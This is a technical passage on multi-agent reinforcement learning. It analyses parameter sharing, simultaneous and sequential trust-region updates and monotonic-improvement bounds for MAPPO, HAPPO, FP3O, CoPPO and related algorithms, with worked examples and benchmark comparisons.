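$$\boldsymbol\pi_\theta(\mathbf a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^n \pi_\theta(a^i \mid o^i)$$

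Each choice of $\theta$ gives one joint policy, so Theorem 1 holds for any pair of old and new weights, as long as observations depend only on the current state. An algorithm that maximises the theorem's lower bound over $\theta$ never lowers the return, because it can always keep the old weights. The guarantee covers only policies that the shared network can represent.

The penalty grows with the number of agents. If ten agents all receive the same observation, the joint KL divergence is ten times that of the shared policy.

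MAPPO's objective instead sums terms that each contain one agent's ratio, and sharing the weights does not make this sum equal the joint objective. The products of ratios missing from the sum can help or harm. In the game with reward $a^1a^2$, two agents with a shared mean $m$ earn $m^2$. If the mean moves by $t$, the separate terms predict a gain of $2mt$, while the true gain is $2mt + t^2$. Every step with a positive predicted gain therefore raises the return. The failure in the last section occurred because the agents moved in opposite directions, which cannot happen with a shared policy.

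A different game gives the opposite result. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 once and receive a reward of 1 if their choices differ. Their shared policy chooses 0 with probability $p$, so the return is $2p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. The return is 0.4998 at $p = 0.49$. Starting from there, each of MAPPO's terms holds the other agent's policy fixed at 0.49. That agent chooses 1 slightly more often than 0, so choosing 0 has a small positive advantage, and both terms push $p$ upward. With exact advantages and a clip width of 0.2, the objective rises until the ratio for choosing 0 reaches 1.2, at $p = 0.588$, where the return is only 0.4845.

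Joint ratios avoid this loss because the game has only one decision, so the joint objective equals the true change in return and is highest at $p = 0.5$. This example shows that MAPPO has no guarantee even when the agents share parameters, although Kuba and colleagues write that it lacks one especially when they stop sharing them.

### The cost of sharing

A shared policy can improve at every update and still end far below the best separate policies. Kuba and colleagues prove this in Proposition 1 with an extreme example. An even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1, once. They receive a reward of 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the other way round. Every other joint action has a reward of 0.

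Separate policies can earn 1 by always producing one of the two patterns. If all agents choose 0 with the same probability $p$, independently of one another, each pattern has probability $p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2}$. The return is therefore

$$J(p) = 2\,[p(1-p)]^{n/2} \;\le\; 2\left(\tfrac14\right)^{n/2} = \frac{2}{2^n}$$

because $p(1-p)$ is never larger than $\tfrac14$, its value at $p = \tfrac12$. The agents can do no better than toss fair coins. This earns half of the optimum with two agents, an eighth with four and about 0.002 with ten.

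The proof assumes that all agents receive the same input. If each agent's observation includes its number, a single network can learn to output 0 for the first half of the team and 1 for the second half, so sharing parameters no longer reduces the reward the team can achieve. One bit per agent, indicating its half, would be enough. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) recommends identity labels for coordination problems, as a strong benchmark to try before other methods.

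Different observations may not help. If each agent sees a private coin toss, the agents' choices remain independent and identically distributed, so the limit of $2/2^n$ still applies. To help, observations have to indicate which half each agent belongs to.

Memory can also let agents with shared parameters act differently. Suppose two agents play the game of differing choices repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.9, and both see the previous choices. They can both follow the rule of choosing by coin toss until their choices differ, then each repeating its own last choice. The return $V$ of this rule satisfies $V = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.9V$, which gives 9.09 out of a possible 10, so the loss from sharing falls from half to 9%.

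### Games in which sharing loses nothing

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, look for games in which a shared policy can be as good as separate ones. Let $M$ be any reordering of the agents. Written for a common reward $r$, their definition of a homogeneous Markov game has three conditions:

1. All agents have the same action space, and the state is a list of local states, $s = (s^1, \dots, s^n)$, which all come from the same set.
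2. Reordering the agents' local states and actions together leaves the game unchanged: $P(Ms' \mid Ms, M\mathbf a) = P(s' \mid s, \mathbf a)$ and $r(Ms, M\mathbf a) = r(s, \mathbf a)$.
3. Each agent observes the full state from its own point of view, through a function $o^i$, and agents that exchange local states also exchange observations: $(o^1(Ms), \dots, o^n(Ms)) = M(o^1(s), \dots, o^n(s))$.

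The definition also requires each $o^i$ to be one-to-one. With three or more agents, exchanging agents 2 and 3 must leave agent 1's observation unchanged, so the observation maps can be one-to-one only if we ignore which of the other agents is which.

In one of their examples, a team of simulated agents has to spread out over a set of landmarks. Each agent sees the landmarks and the other agents relative to its own position. If two agents swap positions and velocities, each sees what the other saw before.

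Their theorem states that in a homogeneous Markov game, the best shared policy based on these observations achieves the same return as the best separate policies. The proof starts from the symmetry of the game. If agents $i$ and $j$ exchange local states, there should be an optimal joint policy in which $j$ does what $i$ did before. Agent $j$ also has the observation that $i$ had before, so both agents respond to that observation in the same way, and one function can describe both.

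Proposition 1's game breaks the second condition when there are four or more agents. With four agents, the joint action 0011 earns 1, but exchanging agents 2 and 3 turns it into 0101, which earns nothing. Chen and colleagues give a different reason, namely that all agents observe the same raw state, which violates the third condition. This explanation fits a version of the game in which the state includes a label for each agent. The reward then depends on labels and actions together, so the second condition holds, and the third also holds once each agent knows which label is its own. (They also describe the game with only one rewarded pattern. The best shared return would then be $1/2^n$, half the value they quote.)

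With two agents, however, Proposition 1's game satisfies all three conditions, and a shared policy still earns only half the optimum. The proof fails when two agents are in the same local state. Swapping them then leaves the state unchanged, so the proof requires them to behave identically, but under every optimal pair of separate policies they choose different actions. The theorem therefore needs a further condition, for example that no two agents are ever in the same local state. Robots at different positions meet this condition, but identical agents that must divide a task may not.

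An earlier result avoids the problem by allowing correlated actions. *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that a symmetric game always has an optimal *joint* policy that is also symmetric. For two agents that need to differ, such a policy chooses 01 and 10 half the time each. It earns the full reward, but agents that draw their actions independently cannot carry it out.

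Symmetry also makes learning easier. Ten agents that can each be in one of two local states have 1,024 joint states, but only 11 cases if all that matters is how many agents are in each state. The same paper uses this to design a version of PPO for very large teams. The algorithm converges to the optimal policy of an idealised game with infinitely many agents, and its data requirements do not depend on team size. *Relational Reasoning via Set Transformers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies learning from a fixed dataset in symmetric games. Its bounds on the distance from the optimal return do not depend on the number of agents for one algorithm and grow logarithmically with it for another. These results concern final performance or data requirements, and they do not guarantee that every update improves the policy.

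Sharing parameters can lead agents to learn a worse policy even when it does not lower the best achievable return. Chen and colleagues tested a soft form of sharing, in which agents repeatedly average their policy weights with those of other agents. Averaging always helped when the agents communicated sparingly, but it sometimes hurt when all agents communicated with one another, for example in a predator-prey task. They suggest that averaging reduces exploration.

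### Why sharing conflicts with sequential updates

HATRPO and HAPPO, Kuba and colleagues' sequential versions of TRPO and PPO, update one agent at a time, and each agent takes the earlier agents' new policies into account. Both methods require the other agents' policies to stay fixed during an agent's update, but when agents share weights, updating one agent changes all of their policies.

The game of differing choices shows the effect. Each agent initially chooses 0 with probability 0.4, so their choices differ 48% of the time. The theoretical penalty is zero because the game has only one decision.

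| | Separate policies | One shared policy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| After agent 1's update | 0.60 | 0 |
| After agent 2's update | 1 | 0 |

Agent 1's best response is always to choose 0. With separate policies, agent 2 can then always choose 1. With a shared policy, agent 1's update makes both agents always choose 0. Agent 2's best response is then to choose 1, but its update makes agent 1 choose 1 as well.

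Changes to the shared weights also accumulate over a round of updates. In *FP3O*, Feng, Xing and colleagues (2023) trained HAPPO with one shared network on a SMAC map with eight agents. The KL divergence from the old policy grew within each round as more agents updated. If eight updates move the weights equally far in the same direction, the total divergence is about 64 times that of one update, because KL divergence is roughly quadratic for small steps. Limiting each update separately therefore does not keep the whole round within that limit.

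Kuba and colleagues compared HATRPO with and without parameter sharing on two simulated robots, one divided between two agents and the other among six. Sharing made training more variable and led to worse final policies, especially with six agents. They relate this difference to Proposition 1. But the agents observed different parts of the robot, so the proposition's assumption of identical inputs does not hold. Sharing also breaks the sequential update, which may explain the result just as well. HATRPO with sharing still did better than MAPPO.

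### FP3O

Feng and colleagues propose an algorithm that should improve the policy whether or not the agents share parameters. FP3O, short for full-pipeline PPO, updates all agents in parallel in two steps. It first splits the joint advantage $A$ into parts $A^1, \dots, A^n$ that add up to $A$, for example equal parts. In the first step, the agents' policies maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \Big( \mathbb E\big[r^i A^i\big] - C\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_k^i, \pi^i) \Big)$$

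The first step resembles MAPPO with a KL penalty and produces a set of intermediate policies. The second step optimises every agent's policy again, with an objective that accounts for the interaction between agents by including the other agents' new policies.

Agents with separate networks can each maximise their own term, but when agents share weights, the algorithm maximises the sum of their terms, and some terms may fall while others rise. The proof adds up the inequalities for all agents, so an improvement in the sum is sufficient.

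The theorem assumes that the agents' policies are independent of one another. For agents with a shared network, this can only mean that they draw their actions independently once the state is given. The second step must also satisfy a constraint:

$$\sum_i \mu(\boldsymbol\pi_{k+1}^{-i}) \ge \sum_i \mu(\boldsymbol\pi_k^{-i})$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected value of $A^i$ when agent $i$ uses its intermediate policy and the other agents use the policies in brackets.

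The proof has a gap because it assumes that the new policies score at least as well in the second step as the intermediate ones. This follows from maximisation only if the intermediate policies satisfy the constraint, which they may not. The second step is also hard to carry out because its objective contains the new policies that the step is supposed to find.

The practical algorithm therefore uses the intermediate policies in place of the new ones and clipping in place of the KL penalty. It also turns the constraint into a check before the second step. If the check fails, the algorithm skips that step and keeps the intermediate policies, which come from an ordinary simultaneous update. Feng and colleagues found that the check agreed with the original constraint more often when they collected more data per update.

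This can lower the return. In the game of differing choices with a shared policy at $p = 0.49$, the first step moves $p$ to 0.588, as it does under MAPPO. The check then fails, and the return drops from 0.4998 to 0.4845. As with TRPO, the theorem applies to an idealised method, not to the algorithm in the experiments.

### Equal ratios in multi-agent TRPO

Li and He (2020), in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization*, take a different approach, in which agents keep separate networks but agree on how the joint policy changes. The agents have private rewards, and the team maximises their sum. Each agent $i$ has a policy $\pi^i(\mathbf a \mid s)$ for the whole team's actions, but uses only the part for its own action when it acts. Agent 2 thus has its own copy of agent 1's policy. The agents maximise the sum of their objectives under the constraint

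$$\frac{\pi^1(a^i \mid s)}{\pi^1_{\text{old}}(a^i \mid s)} = \dots = \frac{\pi^N(a^i \mid s)}{\pi^N_{\text{old}}(a^i \mid s)} \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Li and He show that, if the agents see the full state, this problem is equivalent to TRPO's problem for the joint policy. The agents solve it approximately by exchanging ratios with their neighbours, without revealing their rewards, observations or policies.

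With full observation, the method requires all agents to change their copies of a given policy by the same ratio, but their own behaviour can change differently. If agent 1 raises its probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.6, agent 2's copy of agent 1's policy must also change by a factor of 1.2, while agent 2's own behaviour can stay the same. Kuba and colleagues misread the constraint in this setting when they object that it forces the same ratio on all agents and so restricts the policies much as parameter sharing does.

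The objection is stronger when agents have different observations, in which case Li and He replace the state $s$ in each ratio with the agent's own observation. Suppose agent 1 sees a traffic light that agent 2 cannot. Agent 2's copy of agent 1's policy cannot depend on the light, so equal ratios require agent 1 to change its probability of going by the same factor on red and on green. If the constraint held exactly, agent 1 could not learn to go more often on green and less often on red. Li and He note that the approximation is good if the agents' observations almost reveal the full state, for example through long histories.

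Kuba and colleagues also criticise the KL limit of $\delta/N$ per agent as unsuitable for large teams. With $\delta = 0.01$ and ten agents, each agent has a limit of 0.001. An agent that chooses between two equally likely actions can then move their probabilities to about 0.52 and 0.48, whereas a limit of 0.01 would allow about 0.57 and 0.43. The smaller limit slows learning but keeps the joint divergence within $\delta$.

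### Evidence on shared and separate policies

Feng and colleagues compared full sharing, no sharing and partial sharing, in which each agent has its own final layer. The following results are for a SMAC map on which five marines fight six, and for a simulated walking robot divided between two agents:

| Task and algorithm | Full sharing | Partial sharing | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, MAPPO | 81.3% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
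| SMAC, HAPPO | 18.8% | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| SMAC, FP3O | 93.8% | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Robot, MAPPO | 1,684 | 2,749 | 2,303 |
| Robot, HAPPO | 907 | 2,717 | 2,462 |
| Robot, FP3O | 2,517 | 3,132 | 3,562 |

MAPPO did at least as well with full parameter sharing as with none on all six SMAC maps tested. On the robot tasks, where the agents control different joints, most algorithms did best with partial or no sharing. FP3O had the best or equal best score in 32 of 36 comparisons, so its performance depended less on the level of sharing than that of the other algorithms. These final scores do not show how often an update lowered the return.

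More recent results also suggest that HAPPO's sequential updates work poorly with shared weights. In *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026), HAPPO with sharing had the highest variance of all methods in all three test environments, and some runs on one SMAC map did not converge. The paper's own sequential method, which uses a clipped objective with lower variance, remained stable and competitive. Sequential updates can therefore work with shared weights in practice, although sharing removes their theoretical guarantee.

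According to *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications*, sharing parameters multiplies the effective batch size by the number of agents, because the experience of all matching agents trains the same network. The paper recommends sharing when the interactions between agents are simple, but warns that it may be a disadvantage when the agents need complex coordination. The analysis in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) suggests a more modest benefit, since sharing reduces the number of different policies the learner has to consider but changes the resources needed for learning only by constant factors.

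Separate policies can do better when the agents have different jobs. *CocoRNA* (2026) divides the design of an RNA molecule among several agents, either by position in the sequence or by type of structure. One shared policy did slightly worse than independent policies, which the paper attributes to independent agents being able to specialise in their own part of the task. The small gap suggests that the agents' different observations already let a shared network specialise to some extent.

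A possible compromise is to share parameters only within groups of agents. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that exploration can undermine cooperation when all agents use one policy, and that the shared network's internal representations of cooperative and uncooperative behaviour become harder to separate. The paper considers giving each group its own policy, so a change to the weights affects fewer agents.

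## Simultaneous updates inside a joint trust region

Agents that update at the same time can lower the return because each agent's surrogate objective leaves out the other agents' changes. The resulting error, called the interaction term, shrinks with the square of the step size, as does the error from the shift in state distribution. A penalty that covers both errors therefore restores the improvement guarantee without requiring the agents to update one at a time.

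### A limit on the interaction

Let $\alpha_i$ be the largest total variation distance between agent $i$'s old and new policies in any state, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest absolute advantage of any joint action. As before, $\bar A(s)$ is the expected advantage when all agents use their new policies, and $\bar A_i(s)$ is the expected advantage when only agent $i$ uses its new policy.

To calculate $\bar A(s)$, replace the policies one at a time, from agent 1 to agent $n$. This order exists only in the calculation, since the agents really update together. Write $\Delta^i = \tilde\pi^i - \pi^i$ for the change in agent $i$'s action probabilities. When we replace agent $i$'s policy, agents 1 to $i-1$ already have their new ones, so the expected advantage changes by

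$$\sum_{\mathbf a} \tilde\pi^{1:i-1}\,\Delta^i\,\pi^{i+1:n}\,A_{\boldsymbol\pi}(s,\mathbf a)$$

Agent $i$'s own surrogate uses the old policies of agents 1 to $i-1$ instead. Its error is therefore

$$\sum_{\mathbf a} \big(\tilde\pi^{1:i-1} - \pi^{1:i-1}\big)\,\Delta^i\,\pi^{i+1:n}\,A_{\boldsymbol\pi}(s,\mathbf a)$$

The entries of $\Delta^i$ add up to at most $2\alpha_i$ in absolute value, and those in the bracket to at most $2(\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_{i-1})$. No advantage exceeds $\epsilon$, so adding up the errors of all agents gives

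$$\Big|\bar A(s) - \sum_i \bar A_i(s)\Big| \;\le\; 4\epsilon \sum_{i<j} \alpha_i\alpha_j$$

The bound can be close to tight, as in the matching game from earlier. Two agents earn 1 if they go the same way, and they go left with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so the return is 0.48 and $\epsilon$ is 0.52. If both move by $x$ towards the other's current preference, the return changes by $0.4x - 2x^2$. The bound guarantees a change of at least $0.4x - 2.08x^2$, which is positive for $x$ up to 0.192. The actual change is positive for $x$ up to 0.2.

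With more than one state, we also need the penalty for the state shift. The joint policy moves by at most the sum of the individual distances, so Theorem 1 of the TRPO paper supplies it. Let $G_i = \sum_s \rho_{\boldsymbol\pi}(s)\bar A_i(s)$ be the gain that agent $i$'s surrogate predicts. Then

$$J(\tilde{\boldsymbol\pi}) - J(\boldsymbol\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_i G_i \;-\; \frac{4\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sum_{i<j}\alpha_i\alpha_j \;-\; \frac{4\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\Big)^2$$

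Both penalties are quadratic, so if the surrogates have a positive slope in some direction, a small enough simultaneous step in that direction raises the return.

The penalties still contain products of different agents' steps, so no agent can optimise its part alone. But $2\alpha_i\alpha_j$ is at most $\alpha_i^2 + \alpha_j^2$, which lets us replace the products with separate squares. Each agent can then maximise

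$$G_i - K_n\alpha_i^2, \qquad K_n = \frac{2(n-1)\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4n\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

An agent that keeps its old policy scores zero, so each agent's maximum is at least zero, as is the sum of the maxima. The return therefore never falls. Each agent needs exact advantages, $\epsilon$ and the size of the team, but doesn't need the other agents' new policies.

In the matching game, the discount factor is zero and $K_2$ is 1.04. Each agent changes its action probabilities by 0.096, and the return rises from 0.48 to just under 0.5. Without the interaction penalty, the same agents switched completely and never matched. The guarantee doesn't prevent them from ending up at a poor solution, where each chooses between the two actions with equal probability. Neither can gain by changing alone, although they would earn 1 if both always chose the same action.

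### How the safe step shrinks

When all agents take equal steps, the predicted gain grows with $n$ and the penalty grows roughly with $n^2$, so each agent's safe step shrinks roughly as $1/n$. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.99 and that a step of $\alpha$ gives each agent an expected advantage of $\epsilon\alpha$ in every state, half the largest possible amount. The following steps maximise the guaranteed gain:

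| Agents | With both penalties | With the interaction penalty alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0013 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.00063 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.00013 | 0.028 |
| 27 | 0.00005 | 0.0096 |

With both penalties, the guaranteed gain per update is about $0.063\epsilon$ for every team size in the table. Adding agents provides more directions in which to improve, but it also shortens the steps, which cancels the benefit.

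Almost all of the penalty comes from the state shift. For ten agents, $K_n$ is $397{,}800\epsilon$, and the interaction accounts for $1{,}800\epsilon$ of it. If the policies can change freely in each state, the agents can avoid the state-shift penalty by each maximising $\bar A_i(s) - 2(n-1)\epsilon\,\alpha_i(s)^2$ in every state, where $\alpha_i(s)$ is the agent's distance in that state. Then $\bar A(s)$ is at least zero everywhere, and by the performance difference identity the return cannot fall, whatever states the new policies visit. The table's last column shows the steps this permits. This version usually cannot be used with a neural network, because changing the weights to improve the policy in one state also changes its behaviour in others.

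Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, analyse a method of this kind. They also relate the joint improvement to the individual improvements and cross terms between players. In each state, every agent shifts its probabilities towards actions with higher values, and all agents do so in parallel. For cooperative games with $N$ agents, $m$ actions each and rewards between 0 and 1, their theorem uses the step size

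$$\eta = \frac{1-\gamma}{2Nm}$$

For ten agents with five actions each and a discount factor of 0.99, the step size would be 0.0001. This is small enough for the state-by-state argument above to apply, so no update lowers the return if the action values are exact. Ding and colleagues prove that the agents come within a given distance of a Nash equilibrium after a number of updates proportional to $N$.

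### The theorem for independent ratios

Sun and colleagues sought a guarantee that would cover IPPO and MAPPO directly. Their theorem concerns agents with separate local states. For agent $k$ in local state $s_k$, they define a decentralised advantage for each agent $j$ on the team:

$$A_k^j(s_k,a_k) = r(s_k) + \gamma\sum_{s_k'} p_j(s_k' \mid s_k,a_k)\,v_k(s_k') - v_k(s_k)$$

Here $v_k$ is agent $k$'s old value function, and $p_j$ gives the transition probabilities when agents 1 to $j-1$ use their new policies and the rest use their old ones. The corresponding surrogate contains only agent $j$'s probability ratio:

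$$U_k^j = \mathbb E_{s_k \sim d_k,\; a_k \sim \pi^j}\left[\left(\frac{\tilde\pi^j(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi^j(a_k \mid s_k)} - 1\right)A_k^j(s_k,a_k)\right]$$

where $d_k$ is the normalised distribution of agent $k$'s local state under the old policies. The theorem assumes that no such advantage exceeds $\xi$ in absolute value under any transition model. Let $\alpha$ be the sum over all $N$ agents of the average total variation distance between old and new policies. Theorem 3.7 then states that, for every agent $k$,

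$$J(\tilde\pi_k) - J(\pi_k) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sum_{j=1}^N U_k^j - \frac{2N\gamma\xi\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

The penalty is linear in $\alpha$, which is a problem because the surrogates are too. Agent $j$'s changes in probability add up to twice its total variation distance, so the surrogates together are at most $2\xi\alpha$. The bracket is therefore at most

$$2\xi\alpha\left(1 - \frac{N\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

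This is positive only if $\gamma$ is below $1/(N+1)$, which means below 1/3 for two agents and 1/11 for ten. With ten agents and the usual $\gamma$ of 0.99, the penalty is at least 990 times the largest possible gain. Sun and colleagues write that maximising the lower bound directly gives monotonic improvement. This is true, but at these values the best choice is to keep every old policy, so the policies never change, as with Achiam's fixed-$\epsilon$ algorithm.

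The bound could still limit how much an update loses, since the return falls by no more than the penalty term if the surrogates add up to at least zero. With ten agents, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty term is $19{,}800\,\xi$, whereas returns cannot exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The penalty is linear because one step in the proof is loose. To bound the effect of the change in state visits, the proof multiplies that change by $\xi$, the largest single advantage. The relevant quantity is the expected advantage, $\sum_a(\tilde\pi^j - \pi^j)A_k^j$, which is at most $2\xi$ times agent $j$'s distance in that state. Keeping that distance in the bound would make the penalty quadratic.

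That correction would not be enough, because the surrogates evaluate agent $j$'s policy on agent $k$'s state and action. This requires all agents to have the same local states and actions, and even then the surrogates can miss the effect of agent $j$'s actions. Suppose agent 1 receives a reward of 1 per step while a light is on, and only agent 2 operates the switch. Agent 2 lowers its probability of turning the light on from 0.5 to 0.4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return falls by 0.9. But agent 1's actions do not affect the light, so every decentralised advantage in the definition is zero, and so is every surrogate. If $\xi$ covers only those advantages, the theorem wrongly implies that the return cannot fall. If $\xi$ covers all conceivable transition models, the linear penalty is large enough in this example, but a quadratic penalty would be too small for small policy changes.

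The theorem therefore does not establish improvement for IPPO or MAPPO at ordinary discount factors. The pairwise bound derived above guarantees improvement for small simultaneous steps because it uses the advantage of the joint action, which includes the effect of agent 2's switch.

The advantage $A_k^j$ is also hard to estimate in practice, because it depends on transitions in which some agents already use their new policies, while the agents have data only from the old ones. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from these transitions is infeasible and substitute a biased estimate from a single set of samples. All agents then use the old joint policy's data, so the estimate again leaves out the interaction. The practical version also gives all agents one shared network, but the game of differing choices showed that sharing a network does not restore the guarantee.

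### Dividing the trust region equally

To keep the summed distance below a joint limit $\delta$, Sun and colleagues give each of the $N$ agents a limit of $\delta/N$. They connect this limit to clipping by proving that if an agent's ratios all lie between $1/(1+w)$ and $1+w$, its total variation distance is at most $w$. A joint limit of 0.5 gives a clip width of 0.1 for five agents and 0.05 for ten. This bound is about twice as large as necessary, since ratios in this range keep the distance to at most $w/(2+w)$.

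The pairwise bound justifies the rule, although their theorem doesn't. Keeping the sum of the agents' distances under a fixed limit also keeps the bound's penalties under one. The rule is stricter than the state shift requires, because independent changes partly cancel and the joint policy usually moves much less than the sum suggests.

Suppose ten agents each toss a fair coin, and the joint distance may be at most 0.07. Dividing this limit by ten lets each agent raise its probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.507, which gives a joint distance of only about 0.017. Li and He divide a KL limit instead. A joint KL limit of 0.01 also keeps the joint distance below about 0.07, but dividing it by ten lets each agent reach 0.522, which gives a joint distance of about 0.055.

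This split wastes less because the KL divergences of independent choices add up exactly. With $n$ agents, each agent's distance shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The pairwise bound on the interaction then grows with $n$, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it stays below the state-shift penalty for teams of up to almost 200 agents.

### Clipping and team size in StarCraft

Sun and colleagues tested whether clipping keeps the agents inside a joint trust region, and whether this matters for learning. On a SMAC map with five agents, they tracked the largest and smallest ratios as they increased the number of passes over each batch. The range widened with every additional pass, but more slowly at small clip widths. Some ratios exceeded 1.2 with a clip width of 0.1 and reached 1.6 with a width of 0.3. As with a single agent, clipping discourages large ratios but does not prevent them.

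The total variation distances show a similar pattern. After a first update with 100 passes, every agent's average distance was below 0.2 at a clip width of 0.1. As the width increased, more of the distances exceeded 0.3. Without clipping, they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.8.

At a fixed clip width of 0.1, the sum of the agents' distances grew almost in proportion to the size of the team. Early in training, the sum was below 0.3 on maps with few agents and above 0.5 on maps with many. The number of passes affected it less than the number of agents did. These results support the $\delta/N$ rule's premise that the same clip width allows a larger team to change more in total.

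Short steps also led to better learning. A clip width of 0.1 gave the highest returns on four maps, while returns with widths of 0.5 and 1.0 soon levelled off, especially with ten and 27 agents. For these two teams, Sun and colleagues recommend even smaller widths, such as 0.08, 0.05 or 0.03. But a width of 0.01 was too small for teams of five and eight, whose policies barely changed in each update.

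They describe the returns at 0.1 as improving monotonically, but rising learning curves cannot prove this. As in the earlier tests of IPPO and MAPPO, the results also do not show why shorter steps help.

Sun and colleagues also compared clipping each agent's ratio with clipping the joint ratio, on the maps with 10 and 27 agents. Joint clipping performed better at a width of 0.1, and its lead was larger at 0.5. They consider this larger lead consistent with their theory. They suggest that joint clipping did better even in large teams because splitting the trust region equally may be a poor choice, and they leave the best split as an open question.

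The comparison does not show which kind of clipping is better, because the same clip width allows a much larger joint change under independent clipping. If each agent's ratio can reach 1.1, the joint ratio can reach 2.6 with ten agents and 13 with 27 agents, while joint clipping aims to keep it below 1.1. A fairer test would give independent clipping a much smaller width, in line with the $\delta/N$ rule.

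With clip widths of 0.1 or 0.05, IPPO and MAPPO performed about equally well on four maps. Sun and colleagues conclude that controlling the size of the policy change may matter more than whether the value function sees global information.

### Coordinated PPO

*Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization*, which introduced the algorithm CoPPO, keeps the interaction in the objective instead of covering it with a penalty. Its surrogate uses the expected advantage of the new joint policy, so the only remaining error is the state shift. The paper limits this error by

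$$4\epsilon\left[\frac{1-\gamma\prod_i(1-\alpha_i)}{1-\gamma} - 1\right] = \frac{4\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\,D, \qquad D = 1 - \prod_i(1-\alpha_i)$$

Here $D$ is an upper bound on the probability that the old and new joint policies choose different actions. The printed penalty is again linear in the step size, and the surrogate gain is at most $2\epsilon D/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound can guarantee improvement only if $\gamma < 1/2$.

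This time the proof itself contains the remedy. Its second-to-last line is equivalent to

$$\frac{4\gamma\epsilon\,D^2}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma(1-D)\big)}$$

which is quadratic for small steps. The final simplification discards one factor of $D$. If ten agents each move by 0.0001 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the largest possible gain is $0.2\epsilon$. The printed penalty is $0.396\epsilon$, while the penalty from the earlier line is only $0.036\epsilon$. *Order Matters* lists a quadratic bound for CoPPO. There is also a slip in the definitions: the theorem computes $\alpha_i$ from the total variation distance, but the proof computes it from the KL divergence.

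With the quadratic penalty, exact maximisation over all the agents' policies never lowers the return. The practical algorithm instead uses clipping and splits the joint advantage into a weighted sum of individual advantages $A^i$, which compare agent $i$'s action with its alternatives while the other agents' actions stay fixed. Each agent then maximises its own term. The paper justifies these separate maximisations by replacing the maximum of a sum with a sum of maxima, which is not valid in general because every agent's policy appears in every term.

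Multiplying the ratios of many agents also makes the estimates noisy. The paper proves that the variance of the product is at least the product of the variances, and concludes that it grows at least exponentially with the number of agents. The conclusion is right, but it does not follow from this inequality when the individual variances are below 1. It holds because each ratio averages 1 under the old policy, so the variance of a product of independent ratios is $\prod_j(1+v_j) - 1$, where $v_j$ is the variance of agent $j$'s ratio. If each ratio is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, the variance is 0.04 for one agent, 0.42 for nine and 1.77 for 26.

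CoPPO therefore clips twice. It first clips the product of the other agents' ratios, and then the result multiplied by the agent's own ratio:

$$\mathbb E\big[\min\big(g\,r^iA^i,\ \mathrm{clip}(g\,r^i,\,1-w_1,\,1+w_1)\,A^i\big)\big], \qquad g = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\prod_{j\ne i}r^j,\,1-w_2,\,1+w_2\Big)$$

The experiments used 0.2 for the outer width $w_1$ and 0.1 for the inner width $w_2$. The inner clip keeps agents that change quickly from using up the whole range and leaving another agent no room to learn. Every agent can raise its own ratio to at least $1.2/1.1 \approx 1.09$ before the outer clip takes effect.

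However, double clipping does not enforce a joint trust region. If ten agents all raise their ratios to 1.09, the clipped ratio in each agent's objective is about 1.2, the limit, but the joint ratio is about 2.4. The inner clip only limits how strongly the other agents' changes affect the gradient. Feng and colleagues consider double clipping a workable remedy when products of ratios make FP3O's gradients unstable.

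At the first gradient step on a batch, all ratios are 1, so the other agents' changes have no effect. At later steps, CoPPO weights each agent's advantage by how much more or less likely the others have become to repeat their sampled actions. The paper tests this in a game with four agents and nine actions each. The team receives 50 if all four choose the same action, $-50$ if exactly three do, and $-40$ otherwise. When one agent deviates by chance, the other three should not abandon an action that almost succeeded. CoPPO made smaller changes to these three agents' policies than MAPPO and two other methods, and earned clearly higher rewards on average over 100 runs.

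CoPPO also did better than MAPPO on most of the SMAC maps in the paper, although MAPPO ran without its usual hand-designed state input. Clipping each agent's ratio before multiplying produced less stable gradients and worked less well than clipping the joint ratio. The paper's conclusion describes CoPPO's improvement as "approximately monotonic". This is a fair description of the derivation, but the final scores don't show whether performance improved monotonically during training.

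### Unequal limits for different agents

An equal split does not account for how much the agents affect one another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition*, illustrate this with three agents. Two influence each other's transitions, and the third is independent of both. Equal limits restrict the third agent too much and the other two too little. They call this the trust-region decomposition dilemma.

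They attribute the dilemma to inaccurate estimates of the joint divergence when the agents' policies are treated as independent. But if the agents choose independently, their KL divergences sum exactly to the joint divergence. A better explanation is that KL divergence measures how much an agent's behaviour changes, not how much the change matters to the other agents. If the third agent's action adds its own separate amount to the joint advantage, every product that involves this agent drops out of the interaction term, however far its policy moves. The penalty $4\epsilon\alpha_i\alpha_j$ still applies to pairs that include this agent, because it uses one $\epsilon$ for the whole team.

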